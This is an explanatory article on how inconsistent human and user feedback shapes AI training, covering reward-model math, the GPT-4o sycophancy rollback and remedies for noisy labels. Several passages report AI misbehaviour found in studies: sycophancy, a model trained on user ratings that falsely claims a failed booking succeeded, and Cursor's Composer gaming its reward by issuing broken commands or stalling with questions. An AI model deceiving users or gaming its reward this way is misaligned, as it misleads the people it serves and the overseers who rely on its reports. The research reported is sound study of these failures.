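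With a strong penalty, the result depends on the average scores, but with a weak one, a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose the assistant starts out agreeing half the time and every correcting reply scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 4, for an average of 0.4. Training with a penalty strength of 4 cuts agreement slightly, to 48%, while a strength of 1 raises it to 70%. A company could therefore see flattery fall in a cautious trial with a strong penalty and rise in the full training run with a weaker one, using the same reviewers and the same reward model.

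The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model almost always corrects the customer, training has little agreement to amplify. In computational experiments by Shapira and colleagues, scores often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried.

### From a split opinion to a uniform habit

Lasting disagreement doesn't produce a wrong answer in the same way, because there may be no single right one. Suppose 60% of reviewers want reassurance first, 40% want brevity, and nobody makes mistakes. The Bradley–Terry rule turns the 60% into a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. The gap would be the same if all reviewers wanted reassurance but chose the wrong response by mistake 40% of the time.

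Training multiplies the odds of the reassuring reply by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, raised to the power of 1 / penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows how often an assistant gives the reassuring reply after training if it began by giving it 50% or 1% of the time.

| Penalty strength | Started at 50% | Started at 1% |
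|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The assistant reproduces the reviewers' split only in one cell, where it started evenly balanced and the penalty strength was 1. Below that cell, the assistant almost always does what a modest majority of reviewers preferred. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the term "preference collapse" for the result without a penalty, and notes that it most affects groups with little representation in the data. To the right, the starting model's habits outweigh the reviewers' preferences, even though most reviewers wanted the opposite. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the same term for this case, and reports that it occurred in experiments with two open models.

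Uniform behaviour can suit more customers than varied behaviour. If customers are split 60/40 like the reviewers and the assistant can't tell which kind it is talking to, reassuring everyone suits 60% of them, while reassuring a random 60% and not the rest suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The drawback is that a reward model with a single score for each reply doesn't record the other 40%'s preference, so nobody thinks of letting the assistant ask customers what they prefer, or adapt to a customer who writes in short sentences.

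In practice the gap is often larger than 0.405, because reward models don't learn the split. Datasets usually hold one verdict per pair, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the true share to within ten points takes between 28 and 97 reviews of a fairly divided pair, depending on how sure the company wants to be. Some datasets collect several verdicts but keep only the majority's, which turns 60/40 into 100/0. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on MultiPref found much disagreement over length and format, trained a reward model on majority verdicts. It gave its favoured reply an average 80% chance of winning on pairs where reviewers had disagreed and 79% on pairs where they had agreed. Training on every individual verdict lowered these averages to 66% and 67%, so the model became less confident overall but still couldn't tell contested pairs from settled ones.

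### Pooling groups with different standards

With more than two replies, pooling verdicts can also reverse the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled verdicts ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a verdict but isn't in the data, such as who the reviewer is or which guideline the reviewer was following.

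Suppose the company compares the warm, curt and evasive replies equally often. Everyone ranks the evasive one last, 60% rank the warm one first, and 40% rank the curt one first. The warm reply ranks highest overall. Now suppose the 40% dislike apologies so much that they would rather get a link to the help page than a warm reply.

| Average share of wins | Warm | Curt | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
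| The 40% rank the warm reply second | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| The 40% rank the warm reply last | 60% | 70% | 20% |

In the second row the curt reply wins, although 60% of reviewers prefer the warm reply to each of its rivals. The curt reply's fitted score is 0.31 higher than the warm reply's. If the assistant started out equally likely to give each reply, and the penalty strength were 0.1, it would be curt about 95% of the time. When the company compared only the warm and curt replies, the same reviewers' feedback made it warm 98% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known weaknesses of Borda's rule, under which an option can beat every other one head to head and still lose the overall count.

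The 40% could get the result in the second row by pretending to dislike apologies. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward reviewers for misreporting their preferences in this way.

The theorem assumes a fixed list of replies and a reward model that can give each one any score. Real reward models use a reply's features to score it, even if it was not in their training data, and companies don't compare every pair equally often. It is therefore hard to predict exactly which reply will score highest in a real product, but the result can still depend on which other replies the company happened to include in the comparisons.

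Pooled comparisons also lose the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their many mild preferences outweigh the strong preferences of the few students who can't afford college without it. A support company could make the same mistake by leaving out a sentence on how to reclaim bank fees after a double charge. Most customers would find the sentence unnecessary, but a customer whose rent payment bounced would need it badly.

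More comparisons don't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also proved that the order does come out right when the errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply, which is roughly the random case. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the limit in simulations and in data on choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. As the data grew, a method that used only choices stopped getting more accurate, while one that also used how long each person took to decide kept improving. They haven't tested this on chatbot replies.

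Mixing two guidelines has a similar effect. In Anthropic's public data, some reviewers chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on all these choices has no information about which rule applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of choices separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

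| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness verdicts | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost little helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful reply on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The company would have got this result even if every reviewer had applied their own guideline perfectly.

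### Contradictory comments

Stored comments are not averaged. Suppose one expert writes "open with reassurance" and another writes "skip the apology and give the date". When the next customer complains about two charges, the system may retrieve both comments. The model might apologize briefly and then give the date, which could satisfy both experts. Or it might follow whichever comment comes last in its input or is worded more firmly, and two customers with the same complaint would get different replies.

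Depending on how a system uses feedback, the number of people behind each comment may have very little effect. If thirty experts ask for reassurance and one objects, the objection has little influence on a reward model. But a system that reduces comments to general principles could end up with one principle for each side. In a system that retrieves only the few most similar cases, the objection might even be the only comment the model receives, if it was about a message much like the new one.

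None of the experiments above stored contradictory comments, so it's unclear how often this happens. Contradictions about facts are probably worse than contradictions about tone. If one record gives five to seven days for a reversal and a newer one gives ten, a model that combines the two might tell the customer "five to ten days", which neither expert wrote.

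## When users' ratings and reviewers' judgement conflict

Reviewers work for the company and follow its guideline, but customers who press thumbs up or thumbs down have never seen it. The company therefore can't settle a conflict between the two groups by rewriting the guideline.

User feedback is cheap, plentiful and given in real use, but it records what pleased someone at that moment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

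In April 2025 OpenAI added this kind of feedback to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

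OpenAI then reviewed the new version. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before any customer uses it, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of everyone else. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable test results despite the testers' unease.

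The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from users' complaints. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's written instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

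The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, and the test measured user approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used the product.

A New York Times report of November 2025 makes the warning sound stronger. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint, describes a candidate version that OpenAI called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same report, writes that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The accounts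 differ on whether the reviewers identified the sycophancy or only sensed it, which matters for judging the reviewers.

#### What caused it

OpenAI states as fact that the update contained the thumbs signal, that the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and that the company went ahead despite the testers' doubts. It is less sure why the model became sycophantic. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it more cautiously offered an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

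Small changes can combine to reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects a customer 0.5 points above one that agrees with them, and two new signals each score the agreeing reply 0.3 points higher. With either one added, the correcting reply still leads by 0.2. With both, the agreeing reply leads by 0.1, and training will push the model towards it. Neither post reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would directly show how much that signal contributed.

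OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early-testing stage for users. In August 2025 it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

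### Why people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described the problem eighteen months before the update. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model fitted to those features then predicted which reply the crowd worker had chosen. It got 71.3% of unseen choices right, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour.

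The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of everyday flattery, because the researchers had selected the most convincing agreeing reply out of 4,096 attempts. The difference between 95% and 45% also suggests that people with a misconception may accept a correction more readily if it comes with reasons, although the scores came from a reward model rather than from people.

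Sharma's human raters were crowd workers judging replies to somebody else. People have more reason to like agreement when the reply is about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

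Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back. After the live conversations, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". The experiments compared a version that approved of the user with one that disapproved, and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Participants' greater willingness to return complicates OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction, because if flattery brings people back, a company that measures loyalty may reward it too.

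The newest study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests that the problem is narrower than people liking flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out that agreeing with someone who is right is correct. They had an AI grader judge how far each reply in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Anthropic's crowd workers had judged replies as if they had written the requests, Chatbot Arena's voters were real users comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, took part in a study of how people's values differ. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

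| The user's claim | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears where the user was right. A model could still learn from it to agree with users who are wrong, since "agree with the user" and "agree with the user when they are right" predict the same choices on valid claims. The last row is more worrying, because real users rewarded agreement most strongly on the kind of question where Cheng and colleagues found it did harm. But the three groups judged different conversations, so we can't tell from the table whether the same people would judge differently under different instructions.

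Training on user ratings can teach a model to deceive users, which is worse than flattering them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. A support assistant trained this way would face much the same incentive if its refund tool failed.

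In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training, and OpenAI's offline evaluations had similarly missed the problem. Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and the researchers wrote them to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that such feedback can teach manipulation but not how often it does.

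### Accepted code suggestions

Code editors give users' reactions a much better reputation. Cursor, a company that makes one, offers a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these reactions, using a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

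0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The model therefore does best to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect reactions to it. In September 2025 Cursor announced that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer useless ones to ignore.

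These are the company's own numbers, and they are circular in the same way as OpenAI's A/B test, because Cursor reported the same measure, acceptance, that it had trained the model on. Its later work on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, used signals that are harder to game. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), report that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

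Composer still learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the reward.

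GitHub ran into a simpler version of the problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on whether users accept suggestions can favour large numbers of short, easy ones. The company now also counts how many accepted characters are still in the code later.

That later count is possible because programmers can test code by running it, and the result doesn't depend on their mood. The program runs or fails, usually within minutes, and a programmer who accepted a bad suggestion deletes it. Someone told they were right in a quarrel has no comparable test. They may never hear the other side, and Cheng's participants mistook agreement for objectivity. Feedback on code is still weak when a fault takes a long time to show. For example, a programmer can accept a suggestion with a security hole and keep it for years.

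The double charge falls between these two cases. The customer will probably give a thumbs up to the reckless reply that promises the money the same night. By the next morning the customer will know whether it arrived, so a rating given after the reversal was due would be far more useful than one given in the chat.

Users can also be good judges when they say what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and asked models to improve the replies, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% with it and 26% without. On replies where the researchers had planted errors, seeing the complaint raised the large model's rate from 86% to 96%. When only the version written with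 the complaint fixed a real user's problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An AI grader used in place of a reviewer can therefore reject improvements that came from the user's complaint.

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Here "fixed" means that a model rated the new reply as addressing the complaint, and a reply written after reading the complaint is more likely to address it. People who checked these ratings agreed with them only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). Earlier, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reported that training on such complaints helped on short questions written for a test but not on longer, more complex ones.

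### Should the reviewer outrank the user?

A customer who is sure that the charge for their second account is a mistake will probably prefer a reply that agrees. A reviewer with the billing record knows that this reply is wrong, and gains nothing from it agreeing with the customer. The main argument for letting reviewers overrule users is that reviewers can often see more and have less at stake in the answer.

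Replies also affect people who can't rate them, such as the other person in a quarrel the user asks about. And some users reward replies that a company shouldn't give anyone. Liu and colleagues noticed that people tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. *WildReward* (2026), which trained a reward model on about 186,000 reactions from real users, reports that users often respond badly to correct refusals.

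The objection to letting reviewers overrule users is that it puts the company's taste above the customer's. OpenAI says that its expert testing involves "judgment and taste", which means that a small group of employees decides how ChatGPT should come across to everyone else. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users at the time and conceded that no single default could suit them all. Project Lily's reviewers mark down sycophancy, but they also mark down emojis, which plenty of people like. A company that may overrule its users whenever it suspects flattery can apply that label to anything it finds vulgar. Reviewers can also share an error as easily as customers can, and the company has interests of its own. A support company's guideline, for example, might favour polite replies that discourage refunds, and the customers' thumbs down could be the only sign that something is wrong.

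I think the dispute mostly turns on whether there is something to be right about.

The reviewer's judgement should prevail on the second account, because nobody's preference changes what the billing record shows. The customer's preference matters most in deciding whether the reply should open with an apology or go straight to the date, and a reviewer needs a better reason to overrule it than disliking the style.

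Praise is harder because someone who shows ChatGPT a business plan wants encouragement but also wants the business to survive. A reviewer who marks down empty praise can claim to serve the second wish, but has to guess at it. The Community Alignment figures give that guess some support, since annotators in a study about values didn't reward unwarranted agreement on moral questions. People may like flattery less on reflection than their clicks suggest.

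OpenAI responded to criticism that it was imposing its taste by offering users more control, through custom instructions and a choice of personalities, and by looking for ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. User control works well for emojis and length but less well for agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A customer could use a profile to ask the support assistant to be brisk, but the profile might also make the assistant readier to agree that the charge for the second account is a mistake.

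## Ways to deal with inconsistent feedback

A company can do much to reduce inconsistency among its own reviewers, though it can't train its users to follow a guideline. The right remedy depends on why the reviewers differ. For example, a filter that catches careless clicking can also exclude careful reviewers with unusual taste.

### Clearer rules and joint review

If two rules conflict or a word in the guideline is vague, the easiest fix is to rewrite the guideline. Kraus and Kroll advise running a small pilot first, in which a few reviewers judge the same examples. The team checks whether each disagreement came from a mistake, an unclear rule or the reviewers' own judgement. It then trains everyone with practice rounds and keeps tasks short, because tired people make more mistakes.

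Some disputes will remain. The reviewers can talk each one through, or a third person can judge the example independently and break the tie, but both take time. If two reviewers judge the same 3,000 pairs and agree on 73% of them, the same rate as Ouyang's labellers, they will disagree on 810. Discussing each of those for five minutes would take 135 hours of their combined time. It makes more sense to discuss a few dozen, find the rules that cause the disagreements and change those.

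Having one expert settle disagreements is quicker still. The expert can give the correct answer to a question of fact, such as how long a reversal takes. Judgments about tone depend on the expert's own taste, so following them makes the feedback consistent but not necessarily better.

Clearer rules also have limits. Kraus and Kroll warn that trying to define a vague concept exhaustively can stop reviewers from using their ordinary understanding of it. They gave people definitions, an example and a practice question, then asked them whether questions from PRISM, the public dataset of chatbot scores, called for a subjective or value-based answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.21. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, but much disagreement remained. Kraus and Kroll accepted this disagreement, averaging about 16 answers per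 question and using the averages to choose between two filters for a workplace chatbot.

### Checking and removing reviewers

Better rules don't help with reviewers who don't read them. Kraus and Kroll added one control question to the ten that each person answered, and 6 of their 86 recruits failed it. If it offered the same three answers as the others (yes, maybe and no), someone clicking at random would pass a third of the time, so perhaps three more careless people passed. With three control questions, only one random clicker in 27 would pass them all, but they would take up almost a quarter of a 13-question survey.

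Repeating questions to the same reviewer reveals a different problem, judgement that changes from day to day, and adds little work at the rate Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

Removing reviewers is riskier than checking them. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms may have been judging case by case, and Ouyang and colleagues' screening test didn't produce labellers who agreed more with one another. It therefore seems safest to remove reviewers for failing questions with obvious answers, not for disagreeing with colleagues about tone.

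### Cleaning the data

Often the reviewers are no longer available and developers have only their verdicts. Developers can then look for verdicts that seem wrong and either remove those pairs of replies or reverse the label, so that the rejected reply becomes the preferred one.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 such methods on four public datasets. Some used GPT-4o to score both replies and flagged a pair if the rejected reply scored higher. Others used reward models, including a committee of six public ones that flagged a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected reply higher. The rest used rules of thumb, such as how complex the request was or how much the request helped a model predict the preferred reply. Yeh and Li then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation. The table gives the average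 score that a separate reward model gave each model's replies.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Peking University | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, labels reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

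Removing the pairs that the committee flagged gave the best score on all four datasets, while reversing their labels did worse than no cleaning on three of them. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many came from poor requests, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some already had correct labels. If a reviewer has to choose between the evasive reply about the double charge and the reckless one, reversing the choice only teaches the assistant to give the other bad reply.

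GPT-4o also compared 200 replies from each cleaned model with replies from the uncleaned one. The committee-cleaned models won 65% to 77% of the time if ties count as wins. The gains mostly carried over to other models and training methods, but under one method the same cleaning cut the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

Cleaning costs little because it needs computing but no new reviews. But nobody knows which labels in these datasets were wrong, so Yeh and Li couldn't count how many correct ones the committee discarded. The test is also partly circular. Six reward models selected what to keep and a seventh scored the result, so any preference that reward models share would look like quality. If all six scored warm replies higher, the committee would discard Ana's labels favoring brisk ones as errors.

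### Weighting reviewers by reliability

Yeh and Li's methods ignore who gave each verdict. Developers can use that information if several people judged each pair, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, starts with a rough guess at the right answer for each pair. It then estimates how often each reviewer agrees with those answers, uses the estimates to improve the answers, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

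Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and a third reviewer, Carla, are each right 60% of the time. Ana prefers the curt reply, and the other two prefer the warm one. If the curt reply is really better, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the warm reply is better, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the curt reply is four times as likely to be better, even though it lost the vote. By the same arithmetic, a saboteur who picks the worse reply 90% of the time is also useful, because each of their votes is evidence for the other reply.

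The method drops pairs it classifies as ties. On MultiPref, it classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. The remaining pairs count for more in training when reliable reviewers agree about them. With the scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous verdict from five equally reliable reviewers has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two verdict has a weight of 0.51, so contested pairs still have some influence.

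Huang and colleagues added the method to three existing ways of training on comparisons, and tested it with two small models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Of the 36 resulting scores, 32 rose and 4 fell. With two of the three training methods, the gains were about three points or less. For example, the Llama model's win rate against a GPT-4 model on hard requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The gains were larger with the third method, SimPO, which had gone badly wrong on HelpSteer2. There the Llama model's win rate on a general test rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, but it had been 31.6% before any of this training. (On a version of the test that corrects for length, the repaired model did beat the starting one, by 40.3% to 30.3%.)

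A much simpler remedy got about half of the gain on hard requests. MultiPref's reviewers had rated their confidence in each verdict. Dropping the pairs they were least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, although it slightly lowered the score on the general test. Asking reviewers how sure they are takes a second or two per example.

Collecting several verdicts on every pair costs far more, which may be why few public datasets have them. Estimating a reviewer's reliability also takes many verdicts from that person. Most of the MultiPref reviewers who seemed very unreliable had judged very few pairs, so a company that dismissed people based on these scores would mostly dismiss newcomers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its reviewers, so Huang and colleagues used each verdict's position in the list as a stand-in for the reviewer's identity.

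The larger problem is that the method assumes one underlying preference for each pair. Huang and colleagues say that it isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but it will still rate a reviewer with a steady minority taste as unreliable, and do the same to an expert among people who can't check the facts. If four reviewers keep rewarding the reckless reply and a billing expert keeps rejecting it, the method will give the expert's judgments less weight each time.

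### Keeping the disagreement

When careful people want different things, developers can train a model to predict how people would split, instead of looking for one right answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model this way in *Beyond the Binary*. They had another language model judge each pair of responses ten times and turned the votes into a margin. A ten-to-nothing vote gives a margin of 1, eight to two gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. During training, they subtracted the margin from the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses before calculating the loss.

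Suppose the warm reply scores 1 point above the curt one. If annotators split evenly, the loss stays at 0.31, as in ordinary training. If they all prefer the warm reply, the gap counts as 0 and the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The reward model ends up with larger gaps where people would agree than where they wouldn't.

To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each reply. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be right, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. On pairs unlike the training data where several answers could be right, the correlation rose more, from 0.25 to 0.38, but there were only 34 such pairs.

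Three people's guesses are a poor substitute for the views of a population of users. The ten votes also came from a single model answering with some randomness, so they measure that model's uncertainty. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that such votes could misrepresent real groups. Collecting ten human verdicts per pair would be better, but it would cost ten times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues described how pooled verdicts hide reviewers' different standards, and proposed a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. Developers could use it to avoid replies that most people like but a few hate.

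Even if the company can predict how opinions will split, the assistant still has to choose a reply. The company could train separate models, one on feedback from people who want reassurance and one on feedback from people who want brevity, but then it has to guess which kind of customer is writing. If 60% of customers want reassurance, two models do better than reassuring everyone only if the assistant guesses correctly more than 60% of the time. Splitting 3,000 comparisons the same way would also leave 1,800 to train one model and 1,200 to train the other. The method makes most sense when customers give strong hints about what they want, or when the assistant can ask.

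### Replacing outdated comments

Some comments contradict each other only because a rule has changed. If one stored comment gives five to seven days for a reversal and a newer one gives ten, the older one should be deleted. Databricks says that letting experts delete or overwrite MemAlign's records keeps conflicting guidance from building up, but its published tests measure how well the tool learns from comments, not what happens after a deletion.

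An expert can correct an outdated comment in a minute, but noticing the problem and finding the comment are harder. Putting a date and an owner on every comment would help, as would searching the comments for the old figure whenever a rule changes. Deleting a comment doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

Replacing older feedback with newer feedback is risky when reviewers disagree with each other. If Ana replaces "open with reassurance" with "skip the apology", and Ben changes it back a week later, the product will follow whoever edited the instruction last.

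### Written rules applied by AI graders

A company can also have a model apply written rules instead of asking people for each verdict. Anthropic introduced an influential version of this, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Kraus and Kroll describe it, the model critiques and revises its own replies and learns from the results, without people judging them directly. People still write the principles. Given a principle about reassuring upset customers, the model might criticise its curt reply for ignoring the customer's frustration, add an apology, and train on the new version.

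Graders often use rubrics, like those the strong model wrote in Ye and Benton's experiments. For billing complaints, a reply might earn two points for an apology to an upset customer and three for the correct reversal time, and lose five for a promise the company can't keep. The warm reply then scores 5, the curt one 3, the evasive one 0 and the reckless one −3. This rubric settles Ana and Ben's dispute only because somebody decided that an apology is worth two points.

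The case for AI graders is that they apply one standard to every reply. Their judgments aren't affected by fatigue or by confusion over which version of the guideline is in force. When the guideline changes, an AI grader can judge all the old examples again overnight, whereas a company would have to pay human reviewers to repeat the work. An AI grader's verdicts still vary somewhat, as Opus 4.1's story scores showed, but the company can cheaply average several readings.

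OpenAI compared a model grader with people in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 requests and ranked four replies to each one. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of reply pairs ranked in the same order, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

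#### Written rules are ambiguous too

The 80% agreement doesn't show that the Spec itself made the difference. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the grading model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. OpenAI also calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and expects different grading models to interpret it differently. OpenAI's example is the sentence "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." One grader might apply it to a request for a one-sided political speech and another might not. With a single grader, the company gets consistent verdicts and may never find out that the sentence was unclear.

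OpenAI used the disagreements to look for improvements to the Spec, using both an automated method and a researcher who read the participants' comments. In one conversation, the researcher worked out that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. The automated method also needed hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than the people who knew the Spec's intended meaning could have supplied.

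OpenAI's later version of the Spec, published in October 2026, is organised around five values and, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), drops most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's reason is that the form of a reply should suit the user's language, culture and personal preferences, as shown by the user's own comments and context. Some firmer rules remain. For example, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses that they want to hear it.

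The change makes sense because reviewers persistently disagree, most of all over length and format, but it also gives graders less guidance. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and a grader that has to assess judgement will have more room to interpret than one that counts emojis. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also disputes what OpenAI counts as style, complaining that it cut passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were stylistic.

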